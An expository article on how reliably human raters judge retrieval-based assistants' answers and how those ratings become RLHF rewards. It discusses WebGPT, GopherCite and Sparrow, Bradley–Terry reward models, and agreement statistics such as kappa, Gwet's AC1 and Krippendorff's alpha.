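# Reliability of human ratings as a reward signal for retrieval-based assistants

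## From a human rating to a reward

A retrieval-based assistant is a chatbot that searches the web or a private document collection and writes its answer from what it finds, often with citations. Its language model can produce many different answers to one question, and developers need a way to steer it towards the better ones. No program can compute which of two paragraph-long answers is better, so developers have asked people to rate answers and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They have then trained the language model further to maximise the predicted rating, which is called the reward. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

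Everything the assistant learns in this way depends on the ratings. If two people would disagree about the same pair of answers, or if most people would agree on the wrong one, the reward model learns from the mistake and the assistant learns from the reward model. Following a single rating from the rater's screen to the trained assistant helps show where such faults can enter.

### One rating in WebGPT

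*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) described a system that OpenAI built on its language model GPT-3. The model used a text-only browser, issuing commands to search Bing, follow links, scroll and quote passages. It then composed an answer from the quoted passages, which served as its references. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 human browsing sessions. They then paid contractors to compare pairs of answers to the same question, and collected about 21,500 of these comparisons.

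Each comparison took about ten minutes. The contractor read the question, then the first answer and its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked each claim for relevance and for how well the sources supported it. The contractor then did the same for the second answer. Next, the contractor compared how much unsupported and irrelevant information each answer contained, how useful the information was at each level of support, and how coherent each answer was. Finally, the contractor judged which answer was more useful overall. All of these comparative ratings used the same five options, from "A much better" through "Equally good" to "B much better". For most of the project, contractors had to complete the whole procedure only one time in ten, and otherwise could skip everything except the rating of overall usefulness.

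WebGPT's contractors had to decide whether each claim was supported, which meant that a reliable reference backed it or that it was common knowledge. They did not have to research whether it was true. Nakano and colleagues reasoned that people can judge support more easily than truth, and that researchers can write a less ambiguous procedure for judging it. Contractors used their own judgement to reach a verdict, guided by a rough order of priority: unsupported information, whether the answer dealt with the core question, other helpful information, coherence and citation errors, and finally irrelevance.

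Almost none of this reached the reward model. The researchers trained it only on the final verdict and merged "better" with "much better", so ten minutes of reading produced a single label of A, B or a tie. A contractor who rejected an answer for an invented claim therefore supplied the same label as one who rejected it for rambling. The researchers also tried making the reward model predict some of the other annotations, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy on held-out comparisons.

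### From preferences to numbers

The reward model reads a question together with an answer and its references, and returns one number. To connect such numbers to people's choices, researchers usually take the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its standard form. For a question $q$ and answers $A$ and $B$ with rewards $r(q,A)$ and $r(q,B)$, the probability that a rater prefers $A$ is

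$$P(A \succ B \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(q,A) - r(q,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

If two answers have equal rewards, the probability that raters prefer either one is 50%. On the same scale, which WebGPT used, raters should prefer an answer with a one-point lead about 73% of the time and an answer with a two-point lead about 88% of the time. These predictions depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to every answer to a question would not change them. A reward of 3 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the reward of another answer to the same question.

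Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the recorded choices. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, which *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), a work that fits a separate reward model for each user, writes with a label $y$ for every comparison:

$$\text{loss} = -\big[\,y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y)\log P(B \succ A)\,\big].$$

The label is 1 if the rater chose $A$ and 0 if the rater chose $B$. Suppose the reward model scores $A$ one point higher than $B$. The loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31, if the rater chose $A$, and about 1.31 if the rater chose $B$. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the average loss. WebGPT trained its reward model on about 16,000 comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation.

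A tie fits the same formula with $y = 0.5$. The loss is then smallest when the two rewards are equal, so each tie pulls the two answers' rewards together. Nakano and colleagues treated ties this way, as soft 50% labels. A loss that accepts only winners and losers cannot use ties. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that the standard model often leaves a sizeable gap between the rewards of tied items, and it uses a variant of Bradley–Terry that gives ties their own probability.

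Merging "better" with "much better" discards the strength of each preference, so the reward model can learn the size of the gap between two answers only from how often raters pick one over the other. If 73 of 100 raters prefer $A$, the loss is smallest at a gap of one point; if 90 do, it is smallest at about 2.2 points. But raters might split 73 to 27 because the answers are close or because many of them clicked carelessly, and the loss is the same in both cases.

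The model also assumes, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, that people's preferences are transitive, that a single number determines them, that only the difference between rewards matters, and that comparisons are independent of one another and of who did the rating. The guide adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. WebGPT's data give some reason to worry about the last one, since five of its 56 contractors supplied about half of all the data, counting demonstrations as well as comparisons. If those five shared a taste, the reward model could not separate it from the quality of the answers.

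### What the reward is for

Nakano and colleagues used the finished reward model in two ways. The simpler was best-of-$n$ sampling, also called rejection sampling. The assistant wrote 4, 16 or 64 answers to a question, the reward model scored them all, and the user would see only the one with the highest score. This needs no further training of the assistant, but answering each question takes many times as much computation.

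The other use was reinforcement learning, in which the reward changes the assistant itself. The assistant browsed and answered, the reward model scored the result, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward for drifting from the imitation-trained model they had started with. Without such a penalty, training tends towards answers that the reward model overrates, which is called over-optimisation.

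In WebGPT, using the reward to pick the best of 64 answers worked better than the more complex method of reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to single answers from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time, while they preferred the reinforcement learning model's answers to the same baseline 58% of the time. Combining the two methods gained little. The best WebGPT system used best-of-64 sampling, and raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Human comparisons supplied both the reward and these results, so the percentages are evidence of quality only to the extent that the comparisons measure it.

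### Two successors, and the present

Two systems from DeepMind followed in 2022. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) presented GopherCite, which passed a question to Google Search and answered with a verbatim quote from one of the pages it found. Raters marked whether each answer was plausible and whether it was supported, then chose between two answers. The researchers trained a reward model on 33,242 such pairs. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) presented Sparrow, a conversational assistant that could search the web and show an extract beside its reply. Raters picked the best of several replies. In separate conversations, they tried to make Sparrow break a stated rule, then recorded whether it had. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind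 of rating.

The language models in all three systems are now several generations old, but the systems matter here because their developers published unusually detailed accounts of how they collected and used ratings. The role of human ratings has also changed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), in its September 2026 edition, treats RLHF as one component of a longer process. Another component is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics. AI models also produce much of the feedback that people once gave. Lambert reports that academic studies find preference data from models performs about as well as human data, yet the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

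### Kinds of rating and kinds of rater

WebGPT's raters compared answers. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), comparisons remain common because they are simple and suit models of choice such as Bradley–Terry. Comparisons also help when raters differ in strictness. A strict rater may give an answer 2 out of 5 and a lenient one may give it 4, but they may still agree about which of two answers is better. Rating forms differ in how many options they offer. Lambert describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales without one, and notes that developers commonly reduce either to a winner and a loser before training.

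A score places a single answer on a scale. Nakano and colleagues used scores as a fallback when a rater could see only one of the two answers. On their scale, "bad" meant about as helpful as having no answer, and "very bad" meant worse than that. Without a reference point like this, each rater has to decide what a score of 3 means.

A label is a yes/no judgment about an answer, such as GopherCite's "supported", which WebGPT defined differently. In GopherCite, the evidence had to convince the rater that the whole answer was true, and a rater who knew the answer was false had to mark it unsupported. Even claims that were common knowledge needed evidence. An answer could therefore count as supported under one project's instructions but not the other's, so comparing figures from the two projects requires caution.

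The thumbs up or thumbs down beneath a chatbot's reply is the cheapest rating to collect. It rates one answer rather than comparing two, so the Bradley–Terry formula does not apply to it directly. Lambert points to training algorithms designed for this kind of signal, such as Kahneman–Tversky Optimization.

The people who give ratings differ as much as the forms they fill in:

- Crowd workers take short paid tasks on a public platform. GopherCite's raters came from one, after a screening test.
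- Trained contractors work from long instructions and often stay for months. WebGPT's were mostly graduates, had a video and a detailed document to learn from, and earned pay by the hour.
- An organisation's own staff usually rate small sets that serve as a yardstick. The WebGPT researchers completed about 100 comparisons themselves and checked the contractors' choices against their own.
- Subject experts, such as a doctor who rates medical answers, can catch errors that no reference on the screen reveals.
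- Users rate answers to questions they actually had. They know what they wanted, but nothing obliges them to open a source.

Lambert writes that professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular language models. He lists as an open question whether preferences collected at work carry over to the people who use the product.

### Reliability, validity and two kinds of error

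Reliability is the degree to which different raters, or one rater on different occasions, give the same answer the same rating. In WebGPT, for example, two contractors comparing the same pair of answers agreed on the better one 73% of the time.

Validity is the degree to which ratings measure what they are meant to measure. A rater may reward confidence even in a wrong answer, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns. If every rater did so, their ratings could agree perfectly and still be invalid as a measure of truth. Retrieval adds another way for ratings to be invalid, because a page can support a false claim. When Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters often found its answers plausible and supported, but few of the answers were true.

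Random error differs from rater to rater and averages out when researchers pool ratings. For example, a tired contractor overlooks a missing citation that the next contractor notices. Standard reward modelling tends to treat all disagreement as random error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual assumption as a fixed underlying preference with noise around it. But raters can also disagree without either making an error, because they want different things from an answer.

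Shared error is error that most raters make in the same direction. Suppose an answer repeats the old belief that different parts of the tongue detect different tastes. Most raters may believe this too, and under WebGPT's instructions they could accept it as common knowledge without checking a reference.

For scores, a simple equation shows why the distinction matters. Let rater $j$ give answer $i$ the score

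$$x_{ij} = t_i + s_i + e_{ij},$$

where $t_i$ is the quality the researchers want to measure, $s_i$ the shared error and $e_{ij}$ the random error. If the random errors are independent, average zero and have variance $v$, then the mean of $n$ raters' scores has a random error of variance $v/n$. Ten raters cut that variance to a tenth. The shared error $s_i$ stays exactly as large as it was with one rater, and because it also makes the raters agree with one another, high agreement can hide it.

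## How agreement between raters is measured

WebGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, but how good that is depends on how often they would have agreed by guessing. Two people choosing between two answers by coin flip would agree half the time. Measured from that baseline, 73% is a little under halfway to perfect agreement. Statisticians have devised several coefficients that correct for chance. These give nearly the same value on some sets of ratings, but on others one is near 0.9 while another is below zero.

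### Percent agreement

Percent agreement is the number of answers to which two raters gave the same label, divided by the number they both rated. It works with any set of labels and requires no assumptions about how raters guess. Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that researchers cannot compare it across studies, because it depends on the number of labels and how often each is used. Raters who pick labels at random with equal probability will match on average on half the answers if there are two labels, but on only a third if there are three. If two raters each randomly give 95% of answers one label and 5% the other, they will match on average on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or 90.5%, of the answers, so two real raters who used the labels at those rates and agreed on 90% would have done slightly worse than chance.

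Lopsided labels like these are likely whenever people rate a reasonably good assistant, because most of its answers are acceptable.

### Cohen's kappa

Most corrections for chance share one form. If $p_o$ is the observed proportion of agreement and $p_e$ the proportion expected by chance, then

$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The denominator is the maximum possible agreement above chance, and the fraction is the share of it that the raters achieved. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative number. The coefficients differ in how they estimate $p_e$.

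Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for two raters and unordered categories, and Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, review the many extensions that followed. He estimated chance from each rater's own habits:

$$p_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k},$$

where $p_{1k}$ is the share of answers to which the first rater gave label $k$, and $p_{2k}$ the same share for the second. The formula describes two raters who keep to their usual proportions of each label but hand the labels out without reading anything.

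Suppose two raters label 100 answers correct or incorrect and agree on 90 of them. The table shows two ways this could happen, with the resulting values of kappa and of AC1, a coefficient that the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed as a replacement for kappa.

| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say "correct" | 45 | 90 |
| Both raters say "incorrect" | 45 | 0 |
| Only the first rater says "correct" | 5 | 5 |
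| Only the second rater says "correct" | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In the balanced set, each rater calls 50 answers correct. Chance agreement is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, and kappa is $(0.90 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.80$. In the lopsided set, each rater calls 95 answers correct, so chance agreement is 0.905 and kappa is $(0.900 - 0.905)/(1 - 0.905)$, or about −0.05.

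In the lopsided set, expected chance agreement is over 90%, so a few "incorrect" labels determine kappa. If both raters had rejected two of the 90 answers they both accepted, percent agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.23.

Oddly, kappa can also be higher when one rater is stricter than the other, even if they agree equally often. Suppose two raters both accept 30 of 100 answers, both reject another 30, and disagree on the remaining 40. If the disagreements run equally in both directions, kappa is 0.20. If the lenient rater accepts all 40 and the strict rater rejects them, kappa rises to 0.31, because raters with such different habits would agree less often by chance. Scott's pi pools both raters' labels before estimating chance agreement, so it is 0.20 in both cases. Artstein and Poesio argue that the choice of coefficient depends on whether a researcher wants to know the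 chance agreement between these two particular raters or between any two raters. The latter is probably more useful to a developer who will soon hire new contractors.

### Gwet's AC1

Kappa's formula assumes that any rating could be a guess. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, objected that raters guess only when they are unsure. In his example, two raters agreed on 94.4% of 125 cases, yet Scott's pi was −0.03.

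For AC1 he started from the idea that chance agreement needs two things: at least one rater guesses, and the two labels then match. With two labels, he put the probability of a match after a guess at one half. He could not observe how often raters guess, so he approximated it from the labels. Raters who always guessed would split their labels evenly. If $m$ is the average share of "correct" labels, their variance is $m(1-m)$, which peaks at $1/4$ when the split is even. Gwet took the ratio of the variance to this peak, $4m(1-m)$, as the probability of guessing. Multiplying by one half gives

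$$p_e = 2m(1-m), \qquad\text{or, for } q \text{ labels,}\qquad p_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_k m_k(1-m_k).$$

In the lopsided set, $m$ is 0.95, so chance agreement is 0.095 and AC1 is $(0.900-0.095)/(1-0.095)$, or about 0.89. In the balanced set, $m$ is 0.5, chance agreement is 0.5, and AC1 equals kappa. As one label's share approaches 100%, Cohen's estimate of chance agreement rises towards 1 and Gwet's falls towards 0.

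Gwet tested the coefficients on simulated raters. When 95% of cases were positive and each rater guessed 5% of the time, kappa was on average 32% to 39% below the true reliability, and AC1 was less than 1% below it. However, the simulated raters were always right unless they guessed, and they guessed by flipping a fair coin. Gwet had derived AC1 from much the same assumptions, so the test favours it. Those assumptions do not hold for raters who share a misconception or click "correct" out of habit. For example, two raters who accepted every answer without reading it would get a perfect AC1 of 1.

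### Which coefficient to trust when most answers are good

Xie (2013) compared the coefficients on two raters' binary labels and recommended AC1 over kappa. AC1 is attractive because it stays close to percent agreement when one label dominates, so it roughly tracks how likely a second rater is to give a typical answer the same label as the first.

The case for kappa rests on the unusual answers. In the lopsided set, each rater rejected five answers, and they never rejected the same one. The other rater confirmed 180 of the 190 "correct" labels but none of the 10 "incorrect" ones. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar whose own coefficient is also about −0.05 here, accepts this consequence. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (2011), he writes that a value of zero results when observers cannot tell the items apart or when they assign labels at random.

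That seems the more useful warning for a reward model, which has to learn what separates good answers from bad ones. In the lopsided set, a second rater would not have agreed with any of the rejections. But ten labels are very little evidence, so a developer who got this result should collect ratings on more bad answers before deciding that the raters cannot recognise them.

Both sides of the dispute appear in *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for building and testing retrieval-based assistants. Two people independently judged the output of three small assistants, which answered from an anatomy textbook, a UNESCO policy brief and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. They marked whether each retrieved passage was useful, whether the passages supported each statement in the reference answer and the assistant's answer, and how relevant the assistant's answer was to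 the question. The researchers asked only questions that the documents could answer, so nearly all the statements had support.

The two annotators agreed on 96.7% of the anatomy passages and on 96.7% of the reference statements for *Alice*. Kappa was 0.926 for the passages, where both labels were common, and exactly 0 for the statements, where one annotator found support for all 30 and the other for 29. An annotator who marked every statement "supported" without reading it would also match the other on 29 of 30, so chance agreement equals observed agreement. Readers can learn almost nothing about the annotators from a zero that rests on one disputed statement, and AC1, at 0.966, is the fairer description here. For relevance, both annotators gave every anatomy and policy answer full marks, so chance agreement was 1 and kappa was undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

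But kappa showed an important difference when Rehman and colleagues compared the annotators with a language model acting as an automated judge. On 175 statements from answers about the policy brief, the two people agreed 95.4% of the time, and the model agreed with them 93.1% of the time on average. AC1 was also similar, at 0.948 between the people and 0.926 between the model and the people. Kappa, however, was 0.615 between the people and −0.010 between the model and the people, because the two people often marked the same statements as unsupported, while the model and the people seldom did. The paper describes the model's agreement with people as very strong, though it also reports this difference. Kappa is much more useful for judging whether the model can catch unsupported claims.

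### Several raters and missing ratings

Most rating projects use more than two people. In 1971 Joseph Fleiss extended chance correction to any fixed number of raters per item by counting pairs. If two of three raters call an answer supported and the third disagrees, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so agreement on that answer is one third. For $N$ answers and $r$ raters per answer, with $r_{ik}$ raters giving answer $i$ the label $k$,

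$$p_o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_k \frac{r_{ik}(r_{ik}-1)}{r(r-1)}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k m_k^2,$$

where $m_k$ is the share of all ratings with label $k$. Fleiss' kappa suits unordered labels and gives no credit for near misses. It also inherits the trouble with lopsided labels. Its name causes confusion, too: because Fleiss pooled all the raters' labels to estimate chance, Artstein and Poesio point out, he had really generalised Scott's pi. Two papers that each report a "kappa" may have calculated different things.

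Krippendorff's alpha, which he developed for the systematic coding of texts and has been publishing on since 1970, starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ the average disagreement between two ratings drawn from the whole pool. A researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings $c$ and $k$. For unordered labels it is 0 if they match and 1 if they do not. For numbers it is $(c-k)^2$. For ranks it depends on how many ratings fall between the two:

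$$\delta^2_{ck} = \Big(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c+n_k}{2}\Big)^2,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of ratings at rank $g$. The distance between "fair" and "good" is therefore larger if raters used those two options often.

Alpha works with any number of raters and does not require everyone to rate everything, so it suits a project where each answer goes to whichever contractors are free. Answers with only one rating are excluded because there is no second rating to compare. Being able to choose how to measure the distance between ratings is also a weakness, because the choice changes the result. In Krippendorff's example, four observers rate 12 items, and 7 of the 48 possible ratings are missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as unordered labels, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers.

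Alpha, like kappa, can be low despite high agreement when one label is much more common than the others. For *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) had 37 crowdsourced raters mark whether each of 13 human-like behaviours was present in 924 exchanges with chatbots, with three raters judging each exchange. Raters agreed 85% of the time on whether a chatbot claimed to have a physical body, but alpha was 0.415. The researchers attribute such gaps partly to most behaviours being rare, which makes chance agreement high.

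Rarity does not explain every low alpha in the study. For explicit references to a friendship or romance with the user, agreement was 96% and alpha was 0.101. For empathy, agreement was 56% and alpha was 0.111. Because there were only two labels, these two figures can be used to estimate how often raters marked a behaviour as present. The estimates are about 15% for a physical body, 2% to 3% for a relationship, and about 50% for empathy. Raters judging empathy therefore agreed little more often than if they had flipped coins, while those looking for relationship claims rarely found any. AC1 would be about 0.95 for relationships and 0.11 for empathy, so it distinguishes two cases with similar alphas, but percent agreement and the frequency of each label are enough to distinguish them without it.

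### Partial credit, five-point preferences and ties

A rater who scores an answer 4 disagrees less with a 5 than with a 1. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, allowed for this by giving partial credit. With $q$ ordered options, a common choice is the linear weight

$$w_{jk} = 1 - \frac{|j-k|}{q-1},$$

which gives full credit for the same option, none for opposite ends of the scale, and something in between for the rest. Weighted kappa puts the average credit the raters earned in place of $p_o$, and the average credit they would earn by chance in place of $p_e$. Gwet's AC2 gives the same partial credit but, like AC1, takes chance agreement to be low when one option dominates:

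$$p_e = \frac{\sum_{j,k} w_{jk}}{q(q-1)}\sum_k m_k(1-m_k).$$

Weighted kappa and AC2 both suit two raters using an ordered scale, and AC2 can also be used with more than two. Both depend on weights that someone must choose, and the dispute over lopsided labels applies to them too. When Rehman and colleagues' annotators rated the relevance of answers about *Alice* on a three-point scale, they differed on one of the 30 answers. Weighted kappa was 0.792 and AC2 was 0.982.

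A five-point preference scale such as WebGPT's is also ordered. Linear weights give 0.75 credit when one rater chooses "A much better" and the other "A better", and 0.5 when one chooses "A better" and the other "B better", even though the second pair disagree on the winner. Since WebGPT merged "better" with "much better" before training, it makes more sense to measure agreement on the three remaining options (A, tie and B). Two raters who pick opposite winners then get no credit, and they get 0.5 if one picks a winner and the other a tie.

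The treatment of ties can matter more than the choice of coefficient, so an agreement figure for preferences means little unless readers know how ties were handled. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of answers. They pick the same winner in 60 pairs, both declare a tie in 10, and pick opposite winners in 10. In the other 20, one declares a tie and the other picks a winner. If a tie counts as a third label, the raters agree on 70% of the pairs. If a tie against a winner gets half credit, agreement is 80%. If researchers drop every pair in which either rater declared a tie, agreement is 86% (60 of 70). When the first and second answers win equally often and the raters declare the same number of ties, the corresponding kappas are 0.53, 0.58 and 0.71.

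One advantage of comparisons over yes/no labels is that researchers can shuffle which answer appears as A, so that neither label dominates even if the assistant is very good. With an even split and no ties, kappa and AC1 are both close to $2p_o - 1$, so it makes little difference which one is reported.

### The intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, researchers often report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the answers. Ronald Fisher developed it in the 1920s, and in 1979 Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss set out the forms now in common use. For scores made up of quality, shared error and random error, $x_{ij} = t_i + s_i + e_{ij}$, with the first two unrelated, the correlation is

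$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(t)+\operatorname{Var}(s)}{\operatorname{Var}(t)+\operatorname{Var}(s)+v},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the random error. In the simplest design, with $n$ raters per answer, researchers estimate it as $(MS_B - MS_W)/(MS_B + (n-1)MS_W)$. $MS_B$ and $MS_W$ are the mean squares between and within answers from an analysis of variance.

The intraclass correlation has several forms. If one rater always scores a point below another, the forms that measure absolute agreement count the gap as error, while those that measure consistency do not. Separate forms also exist for a single rater's score and for the average of several raters' scores, and the average form gives a higher value from the same data.

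Like kappa, the correlation from this formula falls when answers become uniformly good. If there is no shared error, and quality has a variance of 1 and random error a variance of 0.5, the correlation is 0.67. If the assistant then improves until its answers hardly differ, and the variance in quality falls to 0.1, the correlation drops to 0.17 even though the raters' errors are no larger. This similarity is to be expected, since Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, describe kappa as directly analogous to the intraclass correlation.

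The numerator of the correlation includes the variance of shared error as well as the variance of quality. Adding shared error with a variance of 0.5 to the original example raises the correlation from 0.67 to 0.75, even though the scores now track quality less well. None of the other coefficients reveals shared error either.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers commonly judge a kappa by a table of labels from Landis and Koch. Values below 0 are "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". Landis and Koch wanted consistent words for discussing an example in which two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted the same patients' records into four classes by how certain they were of multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of the 69 New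 Orleans patients. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for that one example. Bland, in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, stresses that how good a kappa needs to be depends on what people will use the ratings for.

Krippendorff's figures come from content analysis, in which people code newspapers, broadcasts and other texts, and researchers draw conclusions from the counts. He advised researchers to rely on variables with an alpha of at least 0.8, and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.8. These thresholds reflected his judgement of how much disagreement was acceptable in a published finding. Computational linguists later adopted 0.67 as a threshold for their own data. Artstein and Poesio report that, for the same ratings, Cohen's kappa and the version that pools the raters' labels can fall on opposite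 sides of that threshold.

The two traditions can also give the same number contradictory labels. Ibrahim and colleagues used the bands from Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), where alphas below 0.67 are "poor" and those from 0.67 to 0.79 are "moderate". They described their thirteen results as spanning the two bands, but the highest was 0.616, so all were poor. On the older Landis and Koch scale, 0.616 would be "substantial".

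Both sets of cut-offs predate the training of language models on human preferences by decades, and neither accounts for how a reward model uses ratings. A content analyst usually needs each code to be right or nearly right. A reward model is fitted to thousands of comparisons, so it may learn something useful from ratings whose agreement is well below 0.667 if the errors are random and there are enough ratings to average them out. Ratings with agreement above 0.8 could still train it badly if the raters share a mistake. A cut-off for reward modelling would therefore have to depend on the number of ratings and the kind of error in them, which an agreement coefficient does not measure.

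## How well raters agree about answers that cite sources

Published measurements of how well raters agree about retrieval-based assistants' answers range from little better than chance to nearly perfect. Some of this variation comes from the raters, but much of it comes from what researchers asked them to judge and which answers the researchers showed them. Agreement differs between choosing the more useful of two answers, checking a sentence against the passage it cites, and deciding whether an answer is correct.

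### Choosing the more useful answer

Nakano and colleagues judged about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same comparisons to every WebGPT contractor. The contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. If one person declared a tie and the other picked a winner, the researchers counted half an agreement.

Giving half credit for ties barely changes the agreement expected by chance. If the two answers win equally often and a share $t$ of verdicts are ties, chance agreement is $0.5 + t^2/2$. This is 50% with no ties and 52% if a fifth of verdicts are ties. WebGPT's contractors therefore had a chance-corrected agreement of roughly 0.44 to 0.46.

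These contractors spent about ten minutes on each comparison, and each had first completed a paid trial that the researchers checked by hand. The remaining disagreement is therefore unlikely to come mainly from random clicking.

Contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the researchers, who wrote the instructions, 74% of the time. If the researchers had always picked the right answer and the contractors' mistakes had been independent, a 73% agreement rate would mean that each contractor was right, and therefore agreed with the researchers, about 84% of the time. Since contractors agreed with the researchers only slightly more often than with one another, either the researchers made about as many mistakes as the contractors or many of the pairs had no single right verdict.

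Nakano and colleagues also published no separate agreement rate for the five contractors who supplied about half of the data, so readers can infer little about them from the overall rate.

### A university policy assistant

WebGPT's contractors combined everything they noticed about an answer into one verdict. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, instead had raters score two qualities separately. Their study tested JAMN Bot, an assistant in a mobile app that helps university students postpone exams. It retrieves six passages from a small set of documents about deferral policy and the app's procedures, and a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, writes an answer from them.

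Three raters scored the assistant's answers to 43 test questions for groundedness (whether the retrieved documents supported the answer) and correctness (whether the answer was accurate), each on a scale from 0 to 2. A filter blocked four hostile prompts before the assistant retrieved anything, so only 39 answers received a groundedness score.

All three raters gave the same groundedness score to 35 of 39 answers, but the same correctness score to only 24 of 43. Krippendorff's alpha for ranks was 0.894 for groundedness and 0.687 for correctness. Fleiss' kappa, which counts a near miss as a full disagreement, was lower, at 0.848 and 0.519. The drop from alpha to kappa was larger for correctness because the raters often split between a 1 and a 2.

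One rater was a little stricter about correctness than the other two, awarding 49 points in total while they awarded 55 and 56. If the raters had differed only in strictness, with one always scoring at or below the others, the seven-point gap could have produced at most seven split answers. There were 19, so the raters must have disagreed on most of them for other reasons.

The high alpha for groundedness came from favourable conditions, with few documents and answers that ranged from fully to barely grounded. All three raters gave full marks for groundedness to every answer about exam deferrals, while the answers about scheduling averaged only 0.867 out of 2. Raters easily agree about contrasts this large. Only four answers were in dispute, so a few more disagreements would have lowered alpha noticeably.

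### Support, correctness and helpfulness

Nakano and colleagues argued that raters agree more about whether sources support an answer than about whether the answer is true, but they did not measure agreement on each question separately. JAMN Bot's results fit their argument, since a rater may need outside knowledge to judge whether an answer is correct.

However, missing knowledge is probably not the whole explanation. Farinas and colleagues had written a reference answer to every test question, so the raters usually knew the right answer. The many splits between 1 and 2 suggest that they disagreed about how much credit to give an answer that was partly right. For example, an answer might give the correct deadline for a deferral request but leave out the required form. Every rater could see that the documents supported what the answer said, but one might give it full marks for correctness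 while another took off a point for the omission.

Raters also agreed more about support than about correctness in a study with much lower agreement overall. In *The Challenges of Evaluating LLM Applications*, Abeysinghe and Circi tested EdTalk, an assistant that answers questions about long education reports. One expert, who had worked with the reports for more than two years, and one novice rated its answers to 40 questions on five-point scales. The criterion closest to support was hallucinations, or invented information, with an alpha of 0.31. Alpha was 0.12 for correctness, 0.18 for informativeness, 0.31 for relevance and 0.52 for clarity.

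The two raters agreed more about clarity than about correctness, which is odd because clarity seems more a matter of taste. One likely reason is that a rater can judge clarity from the answer alone, but has to find the right part of a long report to judge correctness. Abeysinghe and Circi let their raters consult the reports but did not require it, so one may have checked a figure that the other took on trust. The instructions also left room for interpretation. For correctness, the researchers asked little more than how correct the answer was, and they illustrated only scores of 1, 3 and 5.

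Careful reading also matters when judging whether a source supports a claim, as the largest of these studies showed. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) analysed judgements from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of search systems that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organises. Research teams entered 45 systems that answered search queries and attached citations to each sentence. A trained judge read each sentence with the first passage it cited and decided whether the passage gave full, partial or no support, and OpenAI's GPT-4o made the same judgement. On the 22 topics where judges did not see GPT-4o's labels, the judges and the model agreed on 56% of 6,742 sentences.

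The researchers then drew a random sample of 537 sentences on which the human judge and GPT-4o had disagreed, and a second, independent human judge labeled them again. On sentences the first judge had labeled without seeing GPT-4o's labels, the second judge agreed with the first on 31% and with GPT-4o on 51%. Kappa was −0.03 between the two human judges and 0.29 between the second judge and GPT-4o.

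The 31% comes from a sample of only disputed cases, so it doesn't measure how often two people agree about support in general, but it does allow a rough upper limit. GPT-4o and the first judge agreed on 56% of all the sentences. If the second person had agreed with every one of those labels, and with 31% of the rest, the two people would have agreed on only about 70% overall. With three labels used as often as the first judges used them, that would be a kappa of about 0.54, though actual agreement was probably lower.

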